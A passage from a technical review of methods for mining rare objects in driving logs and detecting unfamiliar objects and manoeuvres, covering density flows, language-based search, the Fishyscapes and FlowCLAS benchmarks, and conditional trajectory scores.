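With every track labelled by hand, the detector reached an AP of 0.602 on large vehicles. Mining 6% of the hidden tracks instead of 3% brought the combined method to 0.612, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that it matches full labelling with about 16% of the human labels. Their supplement shows that this result depends on how exact the boxes have to be. When they required an overlap of 0.7, full labelling reached 0.458 on large vehicles, while the method reached 0.415 with 6% of the tracks and 0.443 with 9%. If a box around a 12-metre truck is correct in every way except its length, it can be as short as 6 metres and still pass at an overlap of 0.5, but it must be at least 8.4 metres long to pass at 0.7. The stricter test matters for a planner that needs to know where the truck ends.

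### How far the result carries

Length is a convenient measure of rarity because it is easy to check, but it captures only one kind. A city bus counts as rare by this measure even on a busy bus route, while an unusual vehicle of normal size does not. Of the 1,268 tracks selected by density, 880 were no longer than 7 metres. Some of these may have been valuable finds, but the experiment didn't measure how many.

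Choosing the largest predicted boxes gave an AP of 0.498 on long vehicles, slightly more than choosing by density, so finding long vehicles alone doesn't require a density model. Density did better over all vehicles, with 0.882 against 0.865, and Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that it also finds vehicles that are rare in other ways. That is plausible, but the tables give one value per method, without error bars, so differences of one or two hundredths are weak evidence.

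Pedestrians have no such convenient measure, so Jiang and colleagues tested on the 5% of labelled pedestrians that the flow rated rarest. Mining 10% of the hidden tracks raised AP on this group to 0.060, compared with 0.038 for the same number of random tracks and 0.111 for full labelling. The test is partly circular because similar scores were used to select the training examples and define the test group. Even an AP of 0.111 is very poor. Some of the rarest "pedestrians" may be labelling mistakes, like those found among the vehicles, and a good detector would not reproduce them.

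The experiment was also easier than real mining. The whole dataset is about six and a half hours of driving, and Jiang and colleagues name its size as a limitation. A fleet's logs include new cities, seasons and sensors, but the hidden clips had none of these because the labelled and hidden clips were a random split of the same training data. When Jiang and colleagues scored vehicles recorded in Kirkland, a separate area with mostly rainy weather, the flow gave them lower likelihoods than vehicles from the usual area. A team that adds a new city to its logs could spend its labelling budget on ordinary cars in the rain. Ranking the objects in each city separately would avoid this, but it would also hide what is new about the city as a whole.

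Finally, density can only be used to rank objects that the detector has found. A vehicle detector may draw no box around a mattress on the road, in which case the mattress never enters the list. Measuring disagreement among five detectors helps a little, because an object that only one of them finds gets a high variance, but it still misses any object that none of the five detect.

### Telling useful rarity from faults and wrong labels

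The objects ranked rarest include both rare objects and mistakes. In the Waymo data, the rarest "vehicles" included wrongly drawn boxes and what were probably traffic cones mislabeled as vehicles. A density score can't separate mistakes from rare objects, because a mislabeled cone and a strange trailer both produce features unlike those of ordinary cars.

Human review is the usual remedy, and it removes many of the candidates. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), a paper on driving models that forget rare scenes, scored images by how infrequent their objects are, adjusting the score so that an image didn't rank highly just for containing many common objects. Reviewers cut the top 1.25%, about 2,500 images, to 1,000 and corrected their annotations, some of which described objects that a model had made up. They also removed scenes that were too easy, so the 60% they removed is not an error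 rate.

A team can run some checks before a person reviews the detections. A real object keeps roughly the same size from frame to frame and moves plausibly, while a reflection tends to flicker or jump. The team can also compare detections with those from a second sensor. Peri (2026), in *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception*, removed many confident but false lidar detections of pushchairs by keeping only those with a camera detection nearby. For mining, it is safer to set the unmatched detections aside for a quick look than to delete them, since the camera detector may have missed exactly the kind of object the team is looking for.

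Grouping the top-ranked objects by vehicle and date can also reveal lidar faults. If half of them come from one car in one week, somebody should inspect that car's lidar before annotators spend time on its recordings. In data that already has labels, a large gap between the human-drawn box and a steady, confident prediction from the detector suggests that the label is wrong.

The final check is whether more data helps, as it should for objects that are "rare" in the sense used here. The team retrains the detector with and without a group of mined objects, then compares the two versions' errors on similar objects held out of training. If adding the group doesn't reduce the errors, its objects were probably hard or faulty, whatever their density. This check takes time and only works for groups large enough to split, so it suits recurring types such as car transporters better than one-off finds.

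### Searching with words and pictures

Engineers can also search driving logs using a model that connects images and language, such as CLIP. An engineer types "person on crutches", and a program ranks all recorded images by how well their features match those of the phrase. The engineer can also use a few example pictures as the query instead of text.

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. The team, mostly from Mercedes-Benz, had people inspect 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets and mark 90 rare types of object and scene, including deer, wheelbarrows, boat trailers and open bonnets. The work took eight months, at more than a minute per image. The thirty rarest types each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images.

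The best model reached a mean AP of 14.3% with text queries. If 100 images contain the object, the first 100 results would include about 18 of them on average. That is far better than random browsing, which would find almost none, but someone would have to look much further down the list to find most of them. Searching with five example pictures was worse, with a best mean AP of 8.3%.

Rare objects are hard to find partly because many are small. In the category with balls, hydrants and shopping trolleys, the median bounding box is smaller than 28 by 28 pixels. The best model compares the query with 4,096 small patches of each image and uses the closest match, so a small object isn't averaged out over the whole image. It did worse than most of the other models on whole scenes such as fog and snow, where no single patch is decisive. Its results for fog also included images with dirty windscreens,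 so language search can turn up sensor faults too.

Training a weaker model on Embacher and colleagues' labels raised its mean AP for text queries from 9.1% to 12.1%. This training requires labelled examples of the rare objects, which a team starting a search usually doesn't have.

The main advantage of a density model over a search engine is that it can find objects nobody has thought of, because nobody has to name them first. However, a team can't use it to look for more of a particular object, such as wheelchairs. When a density ranking turns up one strange vehicle, the team can use a search engine to find others from its picture or a description.

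*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (Tsujimoto, 2025) combines outlier detection with text descriptions. Its system cuts detected objects out of more than 40,000 nuScenes images, computes their CLIP features and picks about 10,000 outliers. The outlier tests flag objects that are easy to isolate or far from their neighbours, so they serve as rough stand-ins for density. A vision-language model then describes each outlier in text, and the system sorts the descriptions into common objects, rare objects and objects on a target list.

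To test the selection, Tsujimoto trained the same lidar detector on different subsets of the nuScenes training data. Each subset contained a fifth of the data, half of it chosen at random.

| Other half of the training data | Mean AP | Motorcycles | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3% | 31.1% | 7.5% |
| Scenes with rare objects of any kind | 44.0% | 31.2% | 7.8% |
| Scenes with motorcycles or bicycles | 44.7% | 34.6% | 11.2% |

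Searching for rare objects in general helped a little. Searching for weak classes by name worked better, at least for those classes, although AP for buses fell from 59.7% to 58.1%. A team that already knows its weak classes should probably search for them by name and use density to find weaknesses it doesn't know about. The overall results were all far below the 56.3% that the detector reached with the full training data. Tsujimoto leaves a direct comparison with other selection methods to future work, so the test doesn't show whether a flow would have chosen better scenes.

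Larger models may narrow the gap in search quality. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) combines a detector that accepts free-text class names with several vision-language models that check one another, and reports finding 96.6% of the relevant nuScenes material, against 47.5% for CLIP. The 96.6% figure is the developer's own and doesn't show how many irrelevant scenes the system also returned. A team would want to know that before relying on the result, since annotators have to look at those scenes too.

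### Programs that search for scenarios

Some situations are unusual because of how ordinary objects move, such as a car that turns left across the recording vehicle's path in the rain. Single images can't capture this motion well. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) is a test with 10,000 descriptions of such situations for 1,000 driving logs from the Argoverse 2 dataset. A system has to decide whether the described event occurs in a log and, if so, when it occurs and which objects are involved.

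Off-the-shelf vision-language models performed poorly. A simple rule that kept every object of the class named in the description was surprisingly hard to beat. Davidson and colleagues had more success with a language model that writes a short program to filter the tracks a detector has already produced. The model builds the program from ready-made functions for actions such as turning, accelerating or changing lanes.

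An engineer can read such a program to find out why it selected a clip, which is harder with a density score. But errors in the program are easy to miss. When Davidson and colleagues used a language model to write programs for the dataset itself, it often swapped the roles, so that "bicycles in front of the car" became a car in front of bicycles. Its program for finding bicycles riding against traffic checked that they were travelling in the opposite direction to the recording vehicle but did not require them to be on the same side of the road as that vehicle, so it would return every cyclist in the oncoming lane.

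Newer systems mainly try to make this approach faster and more robust. *SMc2f* (2026) calls the original method inefficient and searches from coarse to fine. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) runs each program on real logs so the language model can repair it based on the output. It also adds visual checks for things that tracks don't record.

The tracks still break off, swap identities between objects and contain wrong headings, so a car may seem to make a sudden turn that never happened. Peri adds that detectors still struggle with rare classes such as debris and pushchairs. A program can't find a pushchair rolling into the road if the detector never reported one, and density ranking has the same limit.

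### What developers say about their own mining

Jiang and colleagues work at Waymo, but their paper describes research on a public dataset, and they don't say that Waymo chooses its own training data this way.

A later Waymo team, Xu and colleagues, took a different approach to the company's logs. To build a dataset of difficult scenes, they used ten categories, such as construction, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in, plus one for everything else. Most categories have written criteria, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, which the team applied with the help of automatic labels for objects, tracks and predicted motion. For one category, they used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to search the database for particular unusual objects. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic stage selected 6,888 miles for human review.

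Xu and colleagues also asked Gemini to rate the rarity of scenes from 0 to 100 so they could compare their dataset with others. They told it to consider complexity and risk as well as unusualness, so the score is a judgement of how remarkable a scene looks. It can't replace a measurement of how often something occurs in a team's training data.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) described an automated "Critic" that examines the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week. It looks for undesirable driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so that engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases. Because it looks for bad driving, the Critic might miss a strange object that the car passed without trouble, though a density model could still flag it.

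All of this happens after the recordings reach the company. Customers' cars can't send everything they record, and Embacher and colleagues write that large-scale collection from them is infeasible without effective filters that recognise the wanted objects and scenes. They don't describe such a filter, and Waymo's account of the Critic doesn't cover selection on the vehicle. These sources therefore don't show whether any developer uses density to select data in the car.

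Such a trigger would need a threshold set in advance, as a runtime monitor does but offline mining does not. Suppose 1,000 cars each encounter 5,000 vehicles a day and the company can store 500 clips a day. The threshold could let through only one vehicle in 10,000. If heavy rain lowers the likelihoods until one in 100 gets through, the cars will try to send 50,000 clips that day, mostly of ordinary vehicles in the rain. A daily limit for each car would protect the connection, but a car could reach its limit on the first few wet vehicles of the morning, before anything unusual appears.

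## Marking unfamiliar objects in an image, on roads and in other settings

A single score for a whole image can indicate that something is unfamiliar, but not where it is. To locate the object, a detector scores each small part of the image and combines the scores into a map. This worked early on in factory inspection, where normal images look much alike. Road scenes vary far more, and a plain density model often marks the wrong things in them.

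### From grids of features to a map

The features for a map come from a stage where the network still has a separate list for each part of the image. With one list per 16-by-16-pixel block, a 2,048-by-1,024-pixel image has 8,192 lists. Each list also reflects what surrounds its block. A density model fitted to the lists from normal images gives each block a rareness score, and interpolation then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image. The map is therefore coarser than the image, and a brick ten pixels wide, which fills only part of one block, appears as a blurred spot.

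*CFLOW-AD* (Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka, 2021) built such a detector for factory inspection on a network pretrained on ImageNet. It takes feature grids from three depths of the network, because early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to larger structures. A separate flow scores each grid. Each flow also receives a code for each block's position, so it can learn that a pattern is normal in one place and unusual in another.

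The program converts the log-likelihoods to values between 0 and 1, enlarges the three grids and adds them up. It then subtracts each total from the highest total to get an anomaly score. Suppose an intact patch of leather has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and a scratched patch has 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. The totals are 2.6 and 1.6. If 2.6 is the highest total, the intact patch gets a score of 0 and the scratched one a score of 1.

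*FastFlow* (2021) processes the whole grid at once. The small networks inside its coupling layers are convolutional, so they take in neighbouring blocks and preserve the layout of the image. *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* (2022) explains that the probability at each position of the grid then serves as the anomaly score.

### Factories, surveillance cameras and medical scans

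The usual test for factory inspection is MVTec, a dataset with five textures, such as leather and carpet, and ten kinds of object, such as screws and bottles. It has 3,629 training images without defects and 1,725 test images, some with defects. CFLOW-AD reached an AUROC of 0.983 for telling defective images from good ones and 0.986 for telling defective pixels from good ones. The best earlier method, PaDiM, reached 0.979 and 0.975. It fits a Gaussian at each position in the image and uses the Mahalanobis distance as its anomaly score.

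These were record results in 2021, but they overstate the margin over PaDiM because Gudovskiy and colleagues reported the result for each kind of product at whichever image size scored best. For transistors, the pixel AUROC was 0.805 at 512 by 512 pixels, 0.933 at 256 by 256 and 0.980 at 128 by 128. With every image at 256 by 256, the average over all products was 0.979, only slightly above PaDiM. A factory could choose the image size this way only if it had a collection of defective parts.

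CFLOW-AD scored 0.946 and PaDiM 0.921 on a metric that gives large and small defects equal weight. Results for whole images varied by product, from 1.000 for bottles and leather to 0.919 for screws.

The detector processed 27 small images a second on an ordinary graphics card, which is fast enough for many production lines. The paper reports that this is about 25 times the speed of PaDiM, but PaDiM was timed without a graphics card, so part of the difference is due to hardware.

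Gudovskiy and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 15 products, so each model had to learn only one kind of object, photographed in much the same way each time. They did the same for 13 scenes recorded by surveillance cameras on a university campus, but the results were less even, with an AUROC of 0.945 for pixels and only 0.726 for whole frames.

A detector can do well on pixels and badly on frames because a single false detection may be enough to flag a normal frame. If each of 1,024 blocks in a normal frame independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 64% of normal frames will contain at least one false detection. In real images, errors in neighbouring blocks tend to occur together, which lowers this figure, but a good pixel AUROC is still a poor guide to how often a monitor would raise an alarm.

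*FlowCLAS* (Lee, Leveugle and colleagues, 2024) describes flows as an established tool for industrial inspection and medical imaging. One medical detector, AE-FLOW, places a flow inside an autoencoder and combines the likelihood of the compressed code with the error in the rebuilt image. The two signals can complement each other. For example, an autoencoder might rebuild an unusual scan accurately while the flow still gives its code a low likelihood.

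A car can't use a separate density model for every street, and its camera never captures the same view twice. The same model has to treat shop fronts, tram tracks, hedges and wet cobblestones as normal while marking a lost suitcase as unfamiliar.

### Fishyscapes and the difference between pasted and real objects

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) presented what they call the first public benchmark for detectors that mark unfamiliar objects, pixel by pixel, in city driving scenes. Photographs of strange objects on roads are scarce, so the researchers made most of the test images by pasting objects into Cityscapes photographs.

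One set uses cut-outs from the Pascal VOC image collection, limited to classes that don't occur in Cityscapes, such as cows, sofas and boats. A program set each object's size and position at random, placing mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. It also added artificial fog to the background of some images, so that nobody could find the object by comparing the image with the original. A second set uses objects from the web, and Blum and colleagues planned to replace it every three months.

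The third set contains real obstacles from the Lost and Found recordings. Blum and colleagues labelled the whole image because distinguishing an object from both the road and buildings is harder than finding it on a plain road surface. They left out sequences in which the obstacle was a child or a bicycle, since both are normal in Cityscapes.

For their density method, they took features from DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, and fitted a Real NVP flow to about 22 million feature lists. They also fitted flows to several layers and combined the scores. Raw scores differ in scale between layers, so they first subtracted each layer's average score on the training data. One version takes the lowest score across layers, so a block counts as rare only if it is rare in every layer. Another takes a weighted average, with weights learned from a small set of labelled anomalies.

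The table compares the flows with three other methods and with random scores. Each cell gives the AP followed by the FPR95, which here is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged.

| Method | Real obstacles | Pasted Pascal objects | Web objects, March 2019 | Web objects, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.003, 95% | 0.025, 95% | 0.026, 95% | 0.028, 95% |
| Uncertainty of the class scores | 0.029, 45% | 0.154, 40% | 0.236, 33% | 0.238, 38% |
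| Nearest neighbours, one layer | 0.035, 30% | 0.440, 20% | 0.504, 14% | 0.365, 33% |
| Flow, one layer | 0.030, 33% | 0.409, 21% | 0.612, 11% | 0.304, 35% |
| Flow, lowest score over layers | 0.043, 47% | 0.621, 17% | 0.789, 9% | 0.419, 47% |
| Flow, weighted average over layers | 0.047, 24% | 0.572, 13% | 0.732, 6% | 0.404, 27% |
| Extra class for unknown objects | 0.103, 22% | 0.450, 19% | 0.529, 13% | 0.568, 15% |

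The flows did far better on pasted objects than on real ones. Part of the gap comes from obstacle size, since anomalies make up only 0.3% of the pixels in the real images and about 2.5% in those with pasted objects. Even so, the results on real obstacles were poor. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, the weighted version of the flow also flags 24% of the normal ones, so only about one flagged pixel in 86 belongs to an obstacle.

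The flow probably owed some of its success on the March web set to signs of pasting. For the June set, Blum and colleagues improved the pasting program by adding motion blur, blur for distance and a better match of colours. The AP of the lowest-score version fell from 0.789 in March to 0.419 in June, while the two methods based on the network's class outputs held steady or improved. The objects also changed between the two sets, so better pasting may not explain the whole drop. Blum and colleagues conclude that feature-based methods are sensitive to visual appearance.

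The real recordings also look different from Cityscapes. They show housing areas, industrial areas and large car parks, while Cityscapes shows ordinary city streets. A density model can assign an unusual but harmless background a density as low as an obstacle's.

Blum and colleagues also show a failure in which the anomaly's features were close to those of normal pixels and so received a similar likelihood. They could not tell whether the network had given different things the same features or the flow had assigned too much density to regions of feature space without training data. The linear oracle that Li and colleagues later proposed could help distinguish these two causes.

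The paper's conclusion that flows beat nearest neighbours on every dataset holds only for flows that combine several layers. When each method used a single layer, nearest neighbours had the higher AP on three of the four datasets. The two methods used different layers, each chosen by how well the method performed with it on known anomalies, so even the "unsupervised" methods depended on some examples of anomalies.

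The flow has the advantage of leaving the segmentation network unchanged. An alternative is to retrain the network with an extra class for unknown objects, using as examples the Cityscapes pixels that belong to none of the 19 standard classes. This raised the AP on real obstacles to 0.103 but lowered segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.4%.

### Training a flow with pasted outliers

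Lee and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and the space company MDA Space, tried to correct these failures by including examples of strange objects in the flow's training, a practice called outlier exposure. Their program cuts objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and pastes them into Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions.

The features come from DINOv2, the vision foundation model, which stays fixed while the flow trains. The usual maximum-likelihood objective applies only to normal blocks and pulls them towards a Gaussian. A second objective, called contrastive, compares pairs of blocks. It rewards the flow if two blocks of the same kind (both normal or both pasted) end up similar, and penalises it if a normal block resembles a pasted one. For two blocks a and b of the same kind, the loss is

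loss = −log [ exp(a·b / τ) / (exp(a·b / τ) + Σ exp(a·n / τ)) ]

The sum runs over blocks n of the other kind, a·b is the similarity between a and b, and τ is a constant set to 0.13. Suppose a and b have a similarity of 0.9, and there is one block of the other kind. If its similarity to a is 0.1, the loss is 0.002. If it is 0.8, the loss rises to 0.38, and training pushes a and that block apart.

This loss pushes pasted objects away from the centre of the Gaussian only indirectly. It compares shortened versions of the flow's outputs, scaled to length 1, a step the detector drops after training. Pasted objects end up far from the centre only because normal blocks gather there and the two kinds have to separate.

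When the detector runs, it gives each block the score

score = 1 − exp(log p(z) / C)

where z is the flow's output for the block, p is the density of the Gaussian and C is the number of features. Dividing by C keeps the exponential from shrinking to practically zero for every block. The formula leaves out the determinant, the second term of a flow's log-likelihood, so the score is not the density of the features. Järve and colleagues also got better detection from the first term alone. Lee and colleagues present their method as keeping the probabilistic basis of flows, but a user shouldn't read its scores as a measure of how often something occurs in the training data.

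As a last step, a separate segmentation model, SAM 2, divides the image into regions, and the program evens out the scores within each region. This sharpens the objects' edges and removes isolated errors.

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on four sets of real road images and on ALLO, a set of computer-generated images for space robotics. The ALLO images show parts of the International Space Station, sometimes with a foreign object such as a glove or a cable that could damage a robotic arm. The table gives AP and FPR95. UNO, the strongest competing method, also trains on outliers and treats them as an extra class.

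| Test images | FastFlow on DINOv2 features | UNO | FlowCLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, real obstacles (100 public images) | 0.089, 94.4% | 0.818, 1.3% | 0.888, 0.7% |
| Road Anomaly (60 images) | 0.571, 91.8% | 0.885, 7.4% | 0.930, 3.3% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, objects of all sizes | not reported | 0.963, 2.0% | 0.943, 6.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | not reported | 0.932, 0.2% | 0.942, 0.1% |
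| ALLO | 0.135, 65.2% | 0.808, 5.4% | 0.884, 6.6% |

The factory method fails on roads even with modern features. Better features made it worse on the space images, where FastFlow's AP fell from 0.292 with its standard network to 0.135 with DINOv2. Lee and colleagues suspect that the richer features are too complex for the flow, which fits fine details and misses whole objects. In one image, it found only the pink part of a stray helicopter.

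FlowCLAS had the highest AP on four of the five sets, but some of its lead doesn't come from the flow. When Lee and colleagues gave UNO the same DINOv2 features, UNO's AP on the Fishyscapes obstacles rose to 0.856, nearly equal to the 0.861 FlowCLAS had without the smoothing step. On Road Anomaly, FlowCLAS still had a clear lead without smoothing, with an AP of 0.920.

They also varied the training while keeping the flow and a smaller version of the features the same, without smoothing.

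| Training | Fishyscapes, real obstacles | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images only | 0.626, 7.2% | 0.578, 23.7% |
| Pasted objects, with their likelihood pushed down | 0.779, 2.9% | 0.875, 9.9% |
| Pasted objects, contrastive objective | 0.796, 1.6% | 0.884, 5.5% |
| The same, plus segmentation of the 19 classes | 0.807, 1.4% | 0.906, 5.0% |

Most of the rise in AP came from the pasted objects. The contrastive objective added little to AP but cut false alarms by almost half. This reduction may not carry over to other flows. Adding contrastive training to FastFlow raised its AP from 0.291 to 0.408 but roughly doubled its FPR95, from 42% to 85%.

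In the first row, a flow trained without outliers reached an AP of 0.626 on real obstacles, seven times that of FastFlow with larger DINOv2 features. The design and training of a flow can therefore matter a great deal, and one failed attempt doesn't rule out density estimation on road images.

The choice of features mattered even more. The full training method had an AP of 0.810 on the Fishyscapes obstacles with DINOv2 features, but 0.150 with features from DINO, a nearly identical network trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection. Fine-tuning on Cityscapes can also reduce the AP. With one transformer, the AP fell from 0.845 to 0.695, perhaps because the network lost distinctions that aren't needed for Cityscapes.

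### Whether known outliers help with unknown ones

If a detector trains on strange objects, its success on others may only show that they resemble the ones it trained on. When both the normal images and the anomalies are public, a test can't distinguish a detector that flags anything unfamiliar from a classifier that has learned to separate the two collections. For this reason, Blum and colleagues kept most of their benchmark's test images secret and planned to keep changing the objects taken from the web.

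The worry applies to FlowCLAS. Lee and colleagues show it marking a cow in a Road Anomaly image, but "cow" is one of COCO's 80 categories, so FlowCLAS had probably trained on images with cows pasted into them. The result is weak evidence that it can mark kinds of objects that COCO doesn't contain.

However, a density score without outliers also depends on an assumption about anomalies, that they are spread evenly over feature space. Outlier exposure replaces that assumption with a sample of real objects. A collection of cut-out animals, furniture and luggage is probably closer to what appears on a road than an even spread over DINOv2's features.

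The pasted objects also improved detection of real obstacles photographed in place, raising AP from 0.626 to 0.807. The flow therefore can't have learned only to spot the edges of cut-outs, a suspicion raised by the Fishyscapes web images. How well it handles new kinds of object remains an open question.

To settle that question, a team could leave all animals out of the pasted objects and measure how well the detector finds animals, then repeat the test with furniture, vehicle parts and so on. Lee and colleagues compared training with and without outliers but didn't hold out categories this way. Li and colleagues' experiment with keyboards and porcupines suggests that detection would worsen most for unknown things that closely resemble a normal class. On a road, that could be a child who still looks partly like an ordinary pedestrian but wears a costume unlike anything in COCO.

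Until a team has done such a test, it should treat outlier exposure as extra knowledge about the objects in the outlier collection. It can report results separately for test objects inside and outside the collection's categories, which only requires sorting the test images.

### Diffusion models without outliers

Training on outliers may not be necessary. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model only on features from normal images and used it to score individual pixels. They report that it matched or outperformed the leading methods on common road benchmarks.

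The method uses a diffusion model's estimate of how steeply the log-density rises around a point. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the slope is 1 at a distance of 1 from the centre and 5 at a distance of 5. A steep slope therefore suggests an unfamiliar input. The detector doesn't have to calculate the density itself.

The slope of the log-density can be misleading in the gap between two groups. For two equally common Gaussians centred on −3 and 3, with standard deviations of 1, the density at 0 is only about 2% of its peak, but the slope there is zero because the two groups' contributions cancel. Adding a little noise helps because it moves the point to one side. At 0.5 the slope is already 2.2, steeper than at most normal points.

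Galesso and colleagues argue that road scenes are too uniform to be a full test. Their benchmark, ADE-OoD, has indoor and outdoor images, treats 150 categories as normal and contains many kinds of unfamiliar object. They designed the detector to cope with this variety. The diffusion likelihood that Järve and colleagues tested did badly with 200 classes, but it used different features and scored whole images, so the results don't contradict each other.

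FlowCLAS and the diffusion detector are plausibly among the best methods on road images, which would put density-based methods in the top group, but the evidence comes from their developers. Lee and colleagues didn't include the diffusion detector in their comparison, and the newest rivals they tested date from 2024, so their tables can't show which method is best in 2026. The tables show that a flow trained in the ordinary way on normal images performs much worse than the leading methods.

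A team that has a foundation model should also try the simplest option, a nearest-neighbour search over the model's stored features. It needs no training, and the Fishyscapes results show that a flow doesn't necessarily beat it. But searching for thousands of neighbours per image is slow, so Blum and colleagues had to limit the search to one layer and 1,000 of the 2,975 training images.

### Scoring detected objects instead of pixels

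Suspicious pixels must be grouped into objects before a planner can use them. Even an FPR95 of 0.7% leaves about 14,700 falsely flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image, so someone has to decide how large a cluster must be to count as an object. Object-level methods avoid this step by giving one score to each box from an object detector, as when mining driving logs.

In *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted flows to the class scores that a detector computes for each box. They aimed to find unknown objects that the detector had mistaken for known ones, such as a sheep reported as a cow.

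Classes tend to form separate clusters. An ordinary flow can stretch and bend its Gaussian but can't split it, so thin bridges of density remain between the clusters. An unknown object that falls between "cow" and "horse" may land on one of these bridges and look fairly normal.

Feng and colleagues changed the Gaussian instead of adding more layers to the flow. A small network assigns every point z an acceptance probability a(z) between 0 and 1, separately for each class. If Z is the average acceptance probability over the Gaussian, the new base density is approximately

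p(z) = a(z) × Gaussian density(z) / Z

Suppose the network rejects every point in a middle strip that contains half of the Gaussian's probability and accepts all others. Then Z is 0.5, and the density falls to zero in the strip and doubles everywhere else. The base distribution now has two separate parts, so the flow no longer has to stretch one part over two clusters. The full formula includes a correction because the method always accepts the hundredth sample, but this correction is negligible when Z is 0.5.

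They also changed the training objective to balance an accurate overall density against clear separation of the classes. This balance, known as the information bottleneck, turned out to be essential.

In the tests, the detector learned 15 of the 20 classes in Pascal VOC, or 50 of the 80 in COCO, and the rest served as unknown objects. Feng and colleagues measured the share of correct detections that the method kept when only 5% of the unknown objects were accepted as known. The FPR95 used here is 100% minus that share.

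| Score | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.901, 39.9% | 0.882, 38.7% |
| Gaussian mixture (GMMDet) | 0.931, 29.3% | 0.924, 30.5% |
| Flow with an ordinary Gaussian | 0.915, 27.8% | 0.924, 31.8% |
| Flow with a reshaped base, without the new objective | 0.919, 27.5% | 0.924, 31.7% |
| Flow with a reshaped base and the new objective | 0.946, 21.5% | 0.934, 26.7% |

The first number in each cell is the AUROC. The full method was the best on both datasets, but reshaping the base distribution for each class helped very little without also changing the objective. The plain Gaussian mixture had a higher AUROC than the ordinary flow on Pascal VOC and the same AUROC on COCO, so the simpler model is a sensible starting point. Even the best method discards about one in five correct detections on Pascal VOC when it is set to catch 95% of the unknown objects. A driving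 system couldn't ignore that many real cars and pedestrians, though it might treat them with more caution.

The new objective also requires some random noise in the training features, and its performance is sensitive to the amount. With ten times the usual noise, the AUROC on Pascal VOC fell to between 0.10 and 0.72.

The Pascal VOC test used 8,288 correct detections and 660 unknown objects that the detector had mistaken for familiar ones. It left out unknown objects that the detector had overlooked, which a pixel map can still mark.

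### A test on a flying robot

Feng and colleagues also ran the method on a flying robot with an arm, built for inspection and maintenance. They trained its detector, YOLOv7, to find an industrial valve and a small crawling robot, using about 900 computer-generated images. The test used 855 more generated images and 2,078 photographs taken in a mock-up of an industrial site.

The flow had to distinguish detections in the photographs from correct detections in the generated images. The anomalies were therefore real versions of objects the detector had been trained on in simulation. The test shows whether the score can detect a change from simulated to real images, which is useful to anyone who trains in simulation, but not whether the robot would detect an unfamiliar tool on a pipe.

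The method did better than the alternatives at the strict thresholds a robot would use, but all the methods did worse than on the public datasets. Feng and colleagues think this is because the generated images were so realistic. The flow added little to the time and memory that YOLOv7 already needed on the robot's embedded computer, because it processes only a short list of class scores for each box. In the COCO test, the whole flow took up 2.4 megabytes.

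The method scores each image separately, which Feng and colleagues list as a limitation. A robot that circles a valve sees it from many angles, and a few high scores among hundreds of ordinary frames mean something different from a score that stays high throughout.

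## Scoring unusual manoeuvres and sampling rare crashes

A scene can contain only familiar objects and still be an anomaly because of how they move. In a single image, a car driving the wrong way up a slip road looks much like any other car. Its trajectory, meaning its positions over several seconds, is unusual for the road and the surrounding traffic.

Recordings of abnormal driving are scarce, and staging it on public roads is dangerous, so researchers have people act it out in simulators. In the dataset from *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021), two players share a simulated two-lane highway. For *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) replayed real city traffic from the Argoverse dataset and let a person steer one of the cars from a keyboard. Half of the 160 test sequences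 contain abnormal driving, such as tailgating, going the wrong way or abandoning a turn halfway.

Context did little to help the networks detect these manoeuvres, although most of them are abnormal only in relation to the map or other vehicles. The best network received the paths of neighbouring vehicles and reached an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.766 for one that received only the car's own path. A third, which received both the neighbours' paths and the map, reached 0.753. All three were autoencoders that used reconstruction error as their score. Wiederer and colleagues conclude that networks need new training objectives to learn from the context.

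### Density given the road and the traffic

The conditional density p(x | C) measures how common a trajectory x is among drives with the same context C, which can include the map, traffic lights and other road users. The rareness score becomes −log p(x | C).

Suppose 5% of clips show a car approaching a red light, where 99% of drivers stop. In the other clips the road is clear, and one driver in 1,000 makes a hard stop. If stopping and driving on are the only options, we can use probabilities instead of densities and get these rareness scores:

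| | Context ignored | Red light | Clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 3.0 | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| Drives on | 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.001 |

A density model that ignores context assigns a lower probability to a driver stopping at a red light than to one running it. Conditioning on the context reverses this order and makes an unexplained stop on a clear road the rarest of the three events.

Conditioning also removes the rarity of the context from the score, because p(x | C) is the joint density of x and C divided by the density of C. A driver who slows down for a loose horse, as most drivers would, gets an ordinary score even though horses are rare on roads. Detecting the horse requires an object detector or an image score. But if the training data contain only three horses, the model has little evidence of how people drive near one, so its conditional density there is unreliable.

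### Deep-Flow

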